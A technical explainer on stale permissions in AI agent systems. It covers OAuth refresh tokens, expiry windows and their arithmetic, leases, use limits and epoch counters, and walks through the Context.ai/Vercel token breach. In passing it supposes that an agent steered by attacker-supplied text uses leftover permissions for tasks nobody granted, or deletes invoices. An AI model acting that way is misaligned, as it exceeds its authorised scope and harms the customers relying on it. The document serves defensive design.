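# Stale authorisation in agent systems: ending granted powers by expiry and by epoch counters

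## What is stale authorisation, and why does it matter for AI agents?

Stale authorisation is permission that a computer system still accepts after the reason for it has gone. Examples include a contractor's login that still works months after the contract ends and a forgotten phone app that can still read its user's email. The same problem affects AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as editing files or calling online services. An agent's permission to do a job often remains valid after the job ends or the person who granted it changes their mind, because removing it is a separate step that somebody has to remember and that several machines may have to act on.

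### A company with 200 agents

A company might run 200 software-maintenance agents for 50 customers, four to each customer. The agents fix bugs, update libraries and deploy the new versions, which means putting them into service. Each agent makes two calls a second, day and night, so together they make 400 a second. With each call the agent sends a token, a string of characters that lets it write to its customer's code and deploy the result.

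That token is a grant, which is a record or token that gives a named holder permission to perform certain operations on certain resources. A grant can also be a line in a database, such as "agent 17 may write to this repository", which works roughly like a guest list and which the agent never handles. A grant is called a capability if the agent holds it, nobody can forge it, and it both names the resource and carries the right to use it, roughly as a door key does.

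The issuer is the service that creates grants and can withdraw them. The verifier checks a grant before allowing an operation. In this company, the verifier is a gateway, a program between the agents and the customers' repositories. An agent delegates when it passes on some of its authority, for instance by starting a second agent to run the tests and giving it access to the code.

The company's tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, like a cinema ticket. Applications commonly obtain such tokens through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person authorise one application to act on their account in another. In the usual sequence, as Google's developer documentation describes it, the person logs in and agrees to a list of permissions. The application then receives an access token, which works for a limited time, and attaches it to its requests. An application that needs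 longer access can also obtain a refresh token, which is used only to get new access tokens when the old ones expire.

A refresh token keeps a permission going after a short-lived access token expires, and its lifetime is separate from that of the login session in which the person agreed. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) pointed out that signing out of Google does not affect a refresh token. The token keeps working until, for example, the user revokes the application's access or six months pass without use, and an agent that works every day won't reach the six-month limit.

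### Three ways a grant goes stale

Suppose one of the 50 customers assigns its four agents, on a Monday, to move its billing code to a new database library.

A grant can become stale because its purpose has ended. The agents finish on Wednesday, the customer accepts the work, and on Thursday the four tokens can still be used to write and deploy code. This kind of staleness is easy to produce because nobody has to decide to leave the access in place.

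The customer may also cancel the job on Tuesday at noon, and the gateway may go on accepting the tokens even though the issuer has recorded the withdrawal. Whether this can happen depends on what the token contains. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the standard for cancelling OAuth tokens, distinguishes two designs. A token may be a reference that the verifier looks up with the issuer at every call, so the issuer can refuse it the next time an agent presents it. Or it may be self-contained, so the verifier can decide without contacting the issuer. This saves a great deal of traffic at 400 calls a second, but a withdrawal then needs a separate channel to the gateway. Without one, according to the developer guide *Revoking Access*, the issuer can only block further refreshes and wait for the outstanding tokens to expire. Even with such a channel, a withdrawal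 may reach some servers before others.

Finally, a fact behind the grant can change. Suppose the issuer allowed these agents to deploy without human review because the billing code ran in a test environment, on invented data. On Tuesday the customer starts sending real invoices through it. The job is unfinished and nobody has withdrawn the grant, but the condition it was based on is no longer true. Many grants depend on unwritten conditions like this, such as the manager who approved the work still having the authority to approve it, or the agent still running the model version the customer vetted.

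A gateway that receives a self-contained token usually checks its digital signature, a value that only the holder of the issuer's secret key could have computed from the token's contents. The check detects none of these changes, and it is worth seeing exactly why. Write $m$ for the contents of the token, $\sigma$ for the signature and $pk$ for the issuer's public key. The gateway computes

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma) \in \{\text{valid}, \text{invalid}\}.$$

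The end of the migration, the cancellation at noon and the arrival of real invoices change none of the three inputs. The function therefore returns the same answer on Thursday as on Monday, and will return it next year too, unless the gateway discards the public key and so refuses every token the issuer signed with the matching secret key. A valid signature shows that the issuer produced these contents and that nobody has altered them since. Whether the permission should still hold depends on the present state of the world, and the gateway has to get that information from somewhere else.

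The issuer's records are one such source, but checking the token against them fixes only the case of the cancelled job. The records will still show the finished migration as a live grant until someone reports that it is finished, and the same is true of the invoices. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, makes the general point that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a particular request. It recommends that systems decide authorisation afresh at each tool call, for the specific action and in its current context, rather than once when the agent receives the credential.

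### What agents change, and what they do not

Much of this problem long predates language models. Businesses were already losing track of service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people. It is therefore useful to go through the usual claims about how agents differ and ask how much is new.

One agent in the example makes 7,200 calls an hour, so a grant that outlasts its purpose by an hour allows thousands of possible writes. A human employee with a leftover login poses much less risk, since they may never think of using it. The risk is not new to software, though, as an ordinary payment server may well make more calls than the whole fleet of agents.

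Long unattended runs are nothing new either. Backup scripts run every night for years with nobody watching. Print queues have long held work to be done later, though an agent's queued work can be harder to find. *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, an opinion piece from the compliance company Sprinto published by Help Net Security, gives the examples of an agent that has scheduled a job for next week and one that has passed half a task to another agent. Deleting the agent from a dashboard removes neither the scheduled job nor the work it passed on. Why an action can take effect after its authority has ended is a separate problem.

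Sub-agents are a more mixed case. Ordinary services also pass credentials to one another, but mostly along routes engineers laid out beforehand. An agent can decide to start a helper in the middle of a task. Surapani and colleagues warn that such helpers may have separate memories and independent credentials, so someone who withdraws the parent's grant may not know what else to withdraw.

The real difference, it seems to me more useful to say, lies in who picks the action.

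An ordinary program with a leftover permission to deploy will use it only in the ways its code provides for, unless somebody breaks into the program. An agent chooses its actions at run time, based on its instructions and whatever text it reads along the way, some of which may come from an attacker. Theft is the main risk of a leftover permission in an ordinary program, but an agent may also use the permission itself, for a task nobody had in mind when the issuer granted it.

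It is also often less clear who owns an agent. Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of the security company Token Security, argues in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* that the problem of forgotten service accounts is recurring with agents. He says agents make it harder because business users often create them without an access review, and because a friendly chat window hides the credentials behind it.

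### The Context.ai and Vercel breach

A break-in at Vercel that came to light in April 2026 shows how far one such permission can reach. Vercel hosts other companies' websites and applications. The permission belonged to a product of Context.ai, which makes AI agents.

Context.ai released the product, AI Office Suite, in June 2025. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the suite let agents build documents and spreadsheets and, if the user wished, act in the user's other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have let those permissions apply to its Google Workspace, which held the company's email and documents.

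In February 2026, password-stealing malware infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who had been looking for cheats for the game Roblox, according to findings by the security firm Hudson Rock reported in CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*. Hudson Rock thought the attack might have started there. In March, Context.ai detected an intruder in its cloud environment, brought in the forensic firm CrowdStrike, shut down both the environment and the consumer product, and told one customer. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown.

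Both companies disclosed the attack on 19 April. Vercel (2026) traces it from Context.ai to the employee's Google Workspace account, then to the employee's Vercel account, and finally to customers' environment variables. These are settings that a hosted program reads when it runs, and they often hold passwords and keys. Customers can mark them as "sensitive" so that nobody can read them back, but the attacker accessed variables that weren't marked. Context.ai added that the attacker appears to have entered the Workspace with a stolen OAuth token. Vercel later found a small number of other compromised accounts, and it closed the incident on 16 October.

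By the end of March the token had outlived its purpose, because the product it served no longer existed. Shutting down the product's servers does not cancel a token that Google issued and a thief has copied. In its statement of 19 April, Context.ai listed the server shutdown but did not mention cancelling users' tokens in March. That same day, Vercel was urging Workspace administrators everywhere to check for the application. Context.ai places the theft before the shutdown, but neither company's statement gives the date the token was used at Vercel. If the attacker used it before the shutdown, the token may still have had some purpose, depending on whether the employee was still using the product.

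A shorter expiry would have helped in some of these versions of events. If the employee's consent had lapsed after 30 days, for example, unless freshly approved, a trial sign-up from 2025 would have left no usable token to steal in March, and any token that survived the shutdown would have stopped working within weeks. The limit would have had to apply to the consent or the refresh token, because a thief with a working refresh token can replace expired access tokens. The companies mention only an "OAuth token", without specifying which type. Google lets administrators force users to log in again after 1 to 24 hours, but the only outside applications this covers are those that ask for Cloud Platform access.

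Expiry does much less against a thief who acts quickly. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said that the attackers moved with "surprising velocity", and a token that lasts a month would stay valid throughout an attack that takes an afternoon. While the attackers were still inside Context.ai's systems, each renewal could have exposed a fresh token to them. Expiry also would not have narrowed "Allow All" or removed the attackers from accounts that the token had already opened. Lodderstedt and colleagues expect revocation to reduce the abuse of abandoned tokens, but they do not offer it in their standard as a defence against theft in general.

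The stolen environment variables then created the same problem for Vercel's customers. Vercel warned them that deleting their projects, or even their accounts, would not be enough, because the exposed keys might still give access to production systems. Customers had to replace each key at the service that had issued it.

A case like this can also happen without an office suite or a careless click. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reported that attackers had used an unrevoked master key for LiteLLM, software that passes applications' requests to language models, to steal tokens for the code-hosting service GitHub and publish a malicious software package. Each of the 200 agents holds nearly that much power.

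Long-lived grants of this sort appear to be common. In *99% of repository access tokens never expire*, Pogorelec (2026) reports measurements by BlueFlag Security, which also found that 84% of the tokens allowed changes to code and 47% had gone unused for more than 90 days without being revoked. Token Security found that 65.4% of the agentic chatbots in its research had done nothing since their creation, while their credentials remained live. Both companies sell security products, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but even if BlueFlag's 99% were halved, about half of the tokens would have no end date.

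One remedy is to give every grant an expiry time. The other is an epoch counter.

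## How does an expiry time end a power, and how short should it be?

A signature check gives the same result on Thursday as on Monday because none of its inputs has changed. An expiry time adds the current time as an input. The issuer writes into each grant when it stops working, and the gateway compares that time with its own clock, so it can detect an expired grant without contacting any other system.

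### From issue to refusal

The expiry window, which engineers usually call the time-to-live or TTL, is how long after issue a verifier accepts a grant. Suppose that on Tuesday at 11:56 the issuer creates a token for one of the four billing agents, with a window of 15 minutes. The issuer writes the expiry time, 12:11, into the token and signs the token. The agent can't change 12:11 to a later time, because the signature would no longer match the contents.

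Many self-contained tokens use the JSON Web Token format, which stores the expiry time in a field named "exp". *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones et al., 2015) requires a verifier to reject the token from that time on, but it makes the field optional, so a token can conform to the standard and never expire. A company that relies on expiry therefore has to configure its gateway to refuse tokens without the field.

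For each call the gateway now checks the signature and then the time, without contacting the issuer.

An agent still working when its token expires at 12:11 needs a new one. Shortly before then it requests one from the issuer, typically by presenting a refresh token, and the issuer either signs a token that lasts about 15 minutes more or refuses. If the customer cancels the job at noon, the issuer records the cancellation and refuses the next renewal, but the old token works until 12:11, and the agent can make 1,320 calls in those 11 minutes.

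Every copy of the token carries the same expiry time, 12:11, and every gateway with a working clock will refuse it after that. Nobody has to send the gateways a message, and the issuer doesn't need to know where the token is. A cancellation notice can get lost or reach only some of the gateways, and the issuer can't take back a stolen copy.

In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) suggest this arrangement as one way to revoke AI agents' tokens. Tokens would last about five minutes, and an agent whose refresh failed would lose its authority.

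Kerberos, a network login system in which clients show services a "ticket", has a more careful version. *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Neuman et al., 2005) describes renewable tickets with two expiry times. The first ends the current ticket, and the second is the latest time to which any renewal can extend it. At each renewal the issuer may check a list of tickets reported stolen, and it refuses to renew those. A client can't renew a ticket after the first time has passed. A thief can therefore use a stolen ticket only until the first expiry after somebody reports the theft, or until the second time if nobody does.

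Renewal also suits long jobs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling deployed agents, recommends that a controller keep renewing a short-lived permission rather than issue a single long grant, even when the work takes days. Each renewal leaves an entry in the audit record.

### Clocks and leeway

Expiry depends on two clocks, the issuer's and the gateway's, and they may disagree. Let the issuer's clock run $a$ seconds ahead of the true time and the gateway's clock $b$ seconds ahead, with negative numbers for clocks that run behind. Let $T$ be the intended window. A token that the issuer signs at true time $t_0$ carries the expiry time $t_0 + a + T$. Many verifiers also allow a leeway of $\ell$ seconds after expiry, so the gateway accepts the token at true time $t$ as long as

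$$t + b < t_0 + a + T + \ell.$$

The token's actual lifetime is therefore $T + \ell + a - b$. It grows if the issuer's clock is fast or the gateway's clock is slow. For example, a gateway whose clock is 40 seconds slow accepts every token for 40 seconds too long. Errors in the other direction shorten the token's lifetime, which causes early refusals and extra renewals but gives nobody additional access.

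The leeway allowed for clock errors usually matters more than the errors themselves. Jones and colleagues permit a leeway of "no more than a few minutes". A Kerberos service refuses a ticket as expired only when it is past its end time by more than the permitted clock difference. Neuman and colleagues give five minutes as an example of that difference. Microsoft's *IdentityConfigurationElement.MaximumClockSkew Property* also gives five minutes as the default for a setting in the company's .NET software. Okta's *The Effect of System Clock Skew on Authentication Flows* gives the same default for a JavaScript library that checks ID tokens, which tell an application who has logged in.

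A five-minute leeway is a small addition to a token that lasts an hour, but it extends a ten-second token to 310 seconds. The company's 200 agents could then make 124,000 calls before the token stops working, instead of 4,000. Anyone who shortens a token's life to a few seconds must also reduce the leeway and keep the clocks close enough together for the smaller leeway to work.

### Leases, and why ten seconds was enough

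Short terms with renewal come from research on file servers. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) wanted workstations to keep local copies of files without ever reading an outdated one. The server gives a workstation a copy with a lease, a promise that for a fixed term nobody will change the file without that workstation's approval. During the term, the workstation can read its copy without contacting the server. After the term ends, it must extend the lease before reading the file again, and it receives the new version if the file has changed.

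When somebody wants to change the file, the server asks every leaseholder for approval, and each one that agrees discards its copy. If a workstation has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits until its lease runs out and then makes the change, so the delay lasts only ten seconds or so.

Leases covered permissions from the start. To open a file repeatedly from its local copy, a workstation also needed a lease on the information about who was allowed to open it. A gateway that accepts a self-contained token is in much the same position because it relies on a copy of the issuer's earlier decision.

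Unlike a lease, an ordinary token doesn't guarantee that the original won't change during its term. The customer can cancel at noon, and the gateway keeps using the old decision until 12:11. Gray and Cheriton draw the same contrast between leases and the internet's domain name system, whose entries carry a time-to-live but may change before it expires. An issuer can restore the guarantee by treating a cancellation as pending until the last token has expired, and only then telling the customer that access has ended.

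To choose the length of a lease, Gray and Cheriton weighed the cost of extending it against the delay and the unnecessary conflicts that long leases cause. They first worked out how much of a lease is usable. If the server grants a term $t_s$, the workstation gets only

$$t_c = \max\bigl(0,\; t_s - (m_{prop} + 2m_{proc}) - \varepsilon\bigr),$$

where $m_{prop}$ is the time a message spends travelling, $m_{proc}$ the time a machine takes to send or receive it, and $\varepsilon$ an allowance for clock error. A very short lease may be over before it arrives. Gray and Cheriton note that having no lease at all is better than that, because a useless lease still delays writers.

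Now let $N$ workstations each read a file $R$ times a second on average. The read that triggers an extension is followed by about $Rt_c$ reads that need none, so one extension serves $1 + Rt_c$ reads. Each extension takes a request and a reply, and the server therefore handles

$$\frac{2NR}{1 + Rt_c}$$

extension messages a second. With no lease the figure is $2NR$, so a lease reduces this traffic to a fraction $1/(1 + Rt_c)$ of what it was.

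Gray and Cheriton measured $R = 0.864$ reads a second on V, an experimental operating system. With a usable term of ten seconds, the fraction is $1/9.64$, or about 10%. Without leases, consistency checks made up 30% of the server's traffic. A ten-second lease brought total traffic to within 4.5% of the level with a lease that never expired. On a slower network, with a round trip of 100 milliseconds, responses were 10.1% slower with a ten-second lease than with an endless one, and 3.6% slower with a 30-second lease. Gray and Cheriton concluded that 10 to 30 seconds would still be adequate.

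Gray and Cheriton's evidence is thin by modern standards. It comes from one workstation recompiling a program, and they calculated the effects of sharing files among several workstations instead of measuring them. A simulation that replayed the recorded file accesses agreed closely with the formula where no files were shared. A later review, emptysqua.re's *Leases*, says such an evaluation would not get into a modern research journal, although the reviewer likes the abstract approach.

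Ten seconds is a good term for a program that reads about once a second. The formula also applies to agents if $R$ stands for calls. With a ten-second token, an agent that makes two calls a second needs a renewal for one call in 21, or about 5%. If the agent spends most of its time generating text and makes only one call a minute, the fraction rises to 86%, and the token saves little compared with asking the issuer at every call.

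### One short lease for many grants

The same difficulty arose when researchers tried to use leases on the web, where a reader might return to a page only after several minutes. Yin, Alvisi and colleagues proposed volume leases in *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems* (1998). A volume is a group of related files on one server. The client holds a long lease on each file and a short lease on the volume, and it may read its copy of a file only while both are valid. If the client becomes unreachable, the server can change the file as soon as either lease runs out, so it never waits longer than the short lease lasts.

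The short lease is cheap because every file in the group shares it. If the group lease lasts $t_v$ seconds, the lease on file $o$ lasts $t$ seconds and clients read file $p$ at rate $R_p$, then a read of $o$ costs about

$$\frac{1}{t_v \sum_{p} R_p} + \frac{1}{t R_o}$$

renewal requests, where the sum covers all the files in the group. The first term is small when the group as a whole is busy, even if each file in it is not. The second is small because $t$ is long.

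Yin and colleagues tested volume leases in a simulation based on about a million web page reads made by 33 workstations at Boston University in 1995. The records did not show when pages changed, so they simulated the changes. Volume leases needed 32% fewer messages than ordinary leases when the server could wait at most ten seconds to change a page, and 30% fewer when it could wait up to 100 seconds. In a variant, the server holds back notices to clients whose volume lease has lapsed and delivers them if those clients return. This variant needed 39% fewer messages than ordinary leases at the ten-second limit and 40% fewer at the 100-second limit.

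The scheme carries over to agents fairly directly. Suppose the company's 200 agents each made only one call a minute. With ten-second tokens, most of the roughly 33 calls in any ten seconds would need a renewal. Instead, the agents could hold tokens that last a day, and the gateway could hold one ten-second lease covering them all. The gateway would renew the lease every ten seconds, and the issuer would list in each reply the tokens it had withdrawn since the last one. A cancelled agent would lose access within about ten seconds, and the other 199 would be unaffected. However, if the gateway failed to renew the lease, it would have to refuse all 200 agents, so any interruption at the issuer would be more serious.

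Gray and Cheriton had already found a way to avoid some of the notices. For system files that are widely read and rarely changed, their server could regularly broadcast a lease extension to all workstations. To change a file, the server left that file's lease out of the next broadcast and waited for the old term to end, so it didn't need to know who held a copy. An issuer can likewise end a token's power by no longer renewing it and letting it expire.

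### Working out the window

When each agent renews its tokens separately, three formulas give the drawbacks and benefits of an expiry window. Let $A$ be the number of agents and $r$ the total number of calls they make per second. In the example, $A = 200$ and $r = 400$.

The worst moment to revoke a token is just after its issue, when the whole window is still to come. If the company withdraws everything at such a moment, the agents can still make

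$$rT$$

calls. If the revocation falls at a random point in a token's life, the time left is equally likely to be anything between zero and $T$. Its average is $T/2$, and the average number of calls is $rT/2$. Each agent renews once per window, so the issuer handles $A/T$ renewals a second.

The worst case multiplied by the renewal load is $rA$ for any window, so halving the number of possible calls doubles the number of renewals. The figures for the 200 agents are as follows.

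| Expiry window | Calls after revocation, at most | Calls on average | Renewals per second | Calls at most, with five minutes' leeway |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 75 minutes | 1,800,000 | 900,000 | 0.04 | 1,920,000 |
| 15 minutes | 360,000 | 180,000 | 0.22 | 480,000 |
| 5 minutes | 120,000 | 60,000 | 0.67 | 240,000 |
| 1 minute | 24,000 | 12,000 | 3.3 | 144,000 |
| 10 seconds | 4,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 124,000 |
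| 1 second | 400 | 200 | 200 | 120,400 |

Microsoft's identity platform gives each access token a random lifetime between 60 and 90 minutes, with an average of 75. The variation keeps large numbers of tokens from needing renewal in the same minute.

Spreading renewals out also makes the total number of calls after revocation more predictable. The 360,000 calls in the table are possible only if all 200 agents received their tokens at the same moment, perhaps because they all started at nine o'clock. If their renewals fall at independent random times, some tokens have a minute left when the company revokes them and others have 14. The total is then about 180,000 calls, and about 95% of the time it is within 15,000 of that. A single agent can still make anywhere from none to 1,800.

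The average also holds only if agents renew at the last moment. Most would renew earlier to avoid waiting for a new token. If agents replace ten-second tokens after eight seconds, each agent has between two and ten seconds left at any time, or six on average. The company then has to expect 2,400 calls instead of 2,000, and 25 renewals a second instead of 20. Gray and Cheriton add that a client which renews in advance keeps renewing while idle. An agent that waits until it has a call to make avoids this traffic by letting its unused token expire.

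The table suggests that a company should shorten long windows first. Shortening the window from 15 minutes to one minute removes up to 336,000 calls and adds about three renewals a second. Shortening it from ten seconds to one second removes up to 3,600 calls and adds 180 renewals a second, which brings the total to one renewal for every two calls.

An operator can also start from the damage that would be tolerable. If $K$ is the largest acceptable number of calls after a revocation and $\ell$ the leeway, the window should be no longer than

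$$T = \frac{K}{r} - \ell.$$

A customer whose four agents together make eight calls a second might accept 1,000 further calls. With no leeway, the window can be 125 seconds, and if all 200 agents use it, the issuer handles 1.6 renewals a second. A five-minute leeway alone allows 2,400 calls, so the formula gives a negative number and no window is short enough.

Calls also differ in how much harm they can do, so a single time window is rather crude. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes giving agents few standing permissions and lending them others for a limited time. It divides a base period of 60 minutes by a weight that is larger for riskier permissions, so an agent can hold permission to read for at most 60 minutes and permission to write for at most 20. If the agent doesn't return a permission early, the issuer withdraws it at the end of the period without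 needing the agent's cooperation. Those limits would be long for the billing agents, since four of them can make 9,600 calls in 20 minutes, so the operator still has to choose a base period that suits the agents' speed.

### Counting uses instead of seconds

Speed is also the harder quantity in $rT$ for an operator to predict. An agent stuck in a loop may go from two calls a second to 100. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes limiting the number of times an agent can use a credential. The issuer allows $n$ operations, and an agent that has used them up must ask for more, which the issuer refuses if it has revoked the permission. An agent that has used $k$ operations when the issuer revokes its permission can perform at most $n - k$ more, however fast it runs.

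Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity company Okta, compared this with three other strategies in a simulation that divides time into steps called ticks. A single agent copying sales data performed 100 operations per tick. The issuer revoked the agent's permission at tick 0, and the simulation ran for 120 ticks.

| Strategy | Setting | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|---:|
| Expiry time | 60 ticks | 6,000 |
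| Regular check with the issuer | every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Immediate notice of revocation | network delay of 5 ticks | 500 |
| Limit on uses | 50 operations | 50 |

Each strategy produced the same number in all ten runs because nothing in this scenario was random. The simulation therefore confirms that the program follows the formulas, such as 100 operations times 60 ticks, but provides little evidence about real systems. One result also matches its formula less closely than Parakhin reports. His formula for regular checks adds the network delay to the interval between checks, which gives 100 × (5 + 23) = 2,800. He gets the observed 2,400 by setting the delay to one tick instead of five.

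A limit of 50 uses allowed 120 times fewer operations than a 60-tick expiry time, which Parakhin calls the central result. But it also required 120 times as many renewals. At 100 operations a tick, an agent in good standing reaches the limit in half a tick, so it renews twice per tick instead of once every 60 ticks. An expiry time of half a tick would also have allowed 50 operations, with the same number of renewals as the use limit.

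This result does not depend on the chosen numbers. At a steady speed of $v$ operations per tick, an expiry window allows $vT$ operations and needs $1/T$ renewals per tick. A limit on uses allows $n$ operations and needs $v/n$ renewals per tick. The product is $v$ in both cases, so both limits have the same trade-off between exposure and renewals. Parakhin puts the overhead of his method at one renewal per 50 operations, or 2%, rising to 10% for a budget of ten operations. By that measure, the 60-tick expiry has an overhead of less than 0.02%.

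In a second scenario, the two limits happened to be about equally long. Ten agents in a bank each had a 50% chance of acting in any tick, and the issuer revoked a chain of permissions at tick 100. Permissions expired after 120 ticks or were limited to 60 uses, which an agent at that speed would take about 120 ticks to use up. The expiry time allowed 29.9 unauthorised operations on average. The limit on uses allowed 32.3, and its results varied much more from run to run. The timing somewhat favoured the expiry time, since only 20 ticks remained when the revocation came. Even so, the limit on uses shows no advantage of its own when agents are slow.

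In the third scenario, five agents suddenly sped up and a monitoring system revoked their permissions. Parakhin reports 16.0 unauthorised operations with the limit on uses and 2,950.8 with expiry, a factor of 184. That factor mainly reflects his choice of a 3,000-tick expiry window in a 300-tick simulation, which meant that no token could expire before the end. Checks every ten ticks did slightly better than the limit on uses, with 10.8 unauthorised operations.

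A limit on uses caps the number of calls an agent can make with a token, however fast it works. If the company's agents have tokens that last one minute, an agent working normally can make 120 calls with each. If it gets stuck in a loop and makes 100 calls a second, it can make 6,000. A limit of 50 uses per token would stop it after 50 calls at either speed.

A count has the opposite weakness when an agent is slow. An agent that makes one call an hour would take more than two days to use up a budget of 50, and could keep its access for that long after a revocation. An agent that has finished its job makes no calls, so its last few uses remain available indefinitely. A count alone therefore doesn't solve the problem of the billing agents' leftover tokens.

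The two limits therefore work best together, and the call limit can then be higher than 50. Suppose each token lasts one minute or 150 calls, whichever runs out first, so that an idle token still expires within a minute. An agent making its usual 120 calls a minute reaches the time limit first, so the call limit adds no renewals. An agent in a loop reaches the call limit after a second and a half. If the issuer has revoked the agent's permission, the agent can make at most 150 more calls instead of 6,000. If the issuer hasn't revoked anything, the agent's requests for a new token every second and a half are at least easy to notice.

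Two designs combine an expiry time with a limit on the number of uses. In *AgentCap* (2026), the signed token contains an expiry time and an initial number of calls, and the gateway checks the remaining number before each operation. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) keeps the count in a permanent record and adds a validity interval, citing Gray and Cheriton, to limit stale rights. A repeated request for the same approved action returns the existing record, so an agent can't reset the count by asking again.

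Both designs need such a record because a signed token and its copies stay the same after every call, so a gateway can't tell from the token how many calls have been made. If five gateways each keep their own count, a 150-call token may allow 750 calls. If they share one count, they have to check it at every call or divide the allowed calls among themselves beforehand. An expiry time needs no such coordination, since each gateway can read its own clock.

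Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten operations a second shouldn't hold time-limited credentials. His results support adding a limit on the number of uses for such agents, but they don't support removing the time limit. He also points out that a use limit caps the number of harmful operations but not the harm they do. An attacker who controls an agent with 50 uses left can choose the 50 most damaging operations.

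### What expiry leaves undone

An expiry time can't end a power early. If an operator sees an agent deleting invoices at noon and the agent's token expires at 12:11, the operator can't make it expire sooner, and shortening the lifetime of future tokens doesn't change the ones already in use. Even a ten-second token may leave the agent time for 20 more calls, and a single call may be enough to delete a database.

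Some systems rely on notices to end a power early and use expiry only as a backstop. Microsoft issues long-lived tokens that last 20 to 28 hours where customers have continuous access evaluation, a feature that notifies services of certain changes before a token expires. This avoids many renewals. But if a notice fails to arrive, an agent making two calls a second could make about 200,000 calls before a 28-hour token expires. An epoch counter also lets the gateway refuse a token early, but only if the updated count reaches the gateway.

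Expiry also doesn't end a power if the issuer renews every token automatically. If the issuer checks only that a refresh token is genuine, a ten-second access token lets its holder keep the power as long as a token with no expiry would, and the company handles 20 renewals a second with no benefit. The Kerberos standard has the same gap because it allows the issuer to check the list of stolen tickets at renewal but doesn't require it.

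Renewal stops a stale power only if the issuer's records show that it should end, and they may not show that a job is finished. A final deadline that renewal cannot extend, like the second expiry time in Kerberos, ends the power even when nobody has recorded that fact. If the customer's approval for the migration runs until Friday evening, and the agents finish on Wednesday but nobody tells the issuer, they still lose their access on Friday evening. Somebody has to approve the work again before they can continue.

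The deadline has to apply to tokens as well as renewals. In Microsoft's example, an organisation wants its users to log in again every hour, but the platform enforces this only when an application renews its token. A renewal after 59 minutes succeeds and may return a new token that lasts 90 minutes, so nearly two and a half hours can pass between logins. Kerberos prevents this because no renewed ticket can last beyond the deadline.

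Finally, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that before a token expires, an agent may have used it to obtain another token or to start a long-running job that never checks the original token again. Both can continue after 12:11.

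## How does an epoch counter cancel many grants at once?

An epoch counter is a number that the issuer keeps and only ever increases. Each grant records the counter's value at the time of issue, and a gateway refuses any grant whose recorded value is lower than the current one. By adding one to the counter, the issuer cancels every grant it has issued so far, including any it has lost track of. The issuer can cancel grants early this way because the current value is stored outside the token, unlike a signed expiry time, which nobody can make earlier.

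### The algorithm

Suppose the software-maintenance company's counter is at 7. In the pseudocode below, `T` is the expiry window, and `max_age` is the longest time the gateway may rely on a value without confirming it.

```
ISSUER      E = 7            # current epoch, saved on disk

issue(agent, rights):
    return sign(agent, rights, expiry = now + T, epoch = E)

cancel_all():
    E = E + 1                # save this before issuing anything new

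GATEWAY     K = 7            # latest epoch received
            t                # when the gateway asked for it

check(grant):
    if the signature is wrong:   refuse
    if now >= grant.expiry:      refuse
    if now - t > max_age:        refuse    # fail closed
    if grant.epoch < K:          refuse
    allow
```

A token's signature protects its epoch number as well as its expiry time. If an operator sees agents deleting invoices at noon, they can call `cancel_all` once to raise the counter to 8. The gateway refuses all 200 tokens as soon as it receives the new value. Agents that should keep working renew their tokens and get ones marked 8.

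The obvious alternative to an epoch counter is a list of revoked tokens. The issuer gives every token an identifier and sends the gateway the identifiers of the cancelled ones, and the gateway keeps each entry until that token expires. This company could easily store the list, since 200 identifiers of 16 bytes each total 3,200 bytes. But an issuer cancelling a million tokens would have to send 16 megabytes to every gateway, whereas an eight-byte counter is enough for any number of tokens.

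A list also covers only tokens whose identifiers the issuer knows. If an intruder obtained tokens overnight and the issuer's records are incomplete, nobody can write a full list, but incrementing the counter still cancels all of those tokens. But a list can cancel one agent's token and leave the other 199 alone, which a single counter can't do. A company can use both, with the issuer listing individual tokens as needed. After the next increment, the gateway can delete every entry for a token from an earlier epoch.

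### How the gateway learns the new value

An increment has no effect at a gateway that still holds the old value. In the strictest solution, the gateway looks up the current value at every call, so it refuses every old grant it checks after the increment. In the example, this takes 400 lookups a second and gives up the main saving of self-contained tokens.

*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an Internet-Draft, or working document submitted to the internet standards body, proposes an optional check of this kind for agents that spend money. In its example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $2,500 within a day. Before each purchase, the agent reserves part of the budget, and the reservation records the current "admission epoch". The system compares the recorded epoch with the current one again immediately before sending the request to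 the outside provider. An operator can freeze all new purchases at once, but only if the counter, the budget and the reservations share one database that processes changes in order. Schrock warns that a cached status check can't produce an immediate freeze.

Polling requires far fewer requests. The gateway fetches the counter's current value every $p$ seconds. Let $d$ be the delivery delay, the longest time between the start of a successful poll and when the gateway applies the result. If the issuer advances the counter at time 0, a poll that began just before then may still return the old value. The next poll begins no later than time $p$, and the gateway applies the new value by time $p + d$.

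Replies can also go missing, so the gateway sets `max_age` to $p + d$. Any poll that returned the old value must have begun before time 0, and the gateway therefore stops relying on it by $p + d$ even if every later poll fails. Let $R$ be the time left until the gateway would refuse the token as expired, including any leeway. An old grant then works for at most

$$W = \min(p + d,\; R).$$

This holds for a gateway that fails closed, meaning it refuses requests when it can't get current revocation information. A gateway that fails open allows those requests. An outage may keep it from receiving the new value until the old tokens expire, so its only limit is $R$. The $p + d$ limit doesn't require the issuer's and gateway's clocks to agree, because the gateway measures elapsed time on its own clock.

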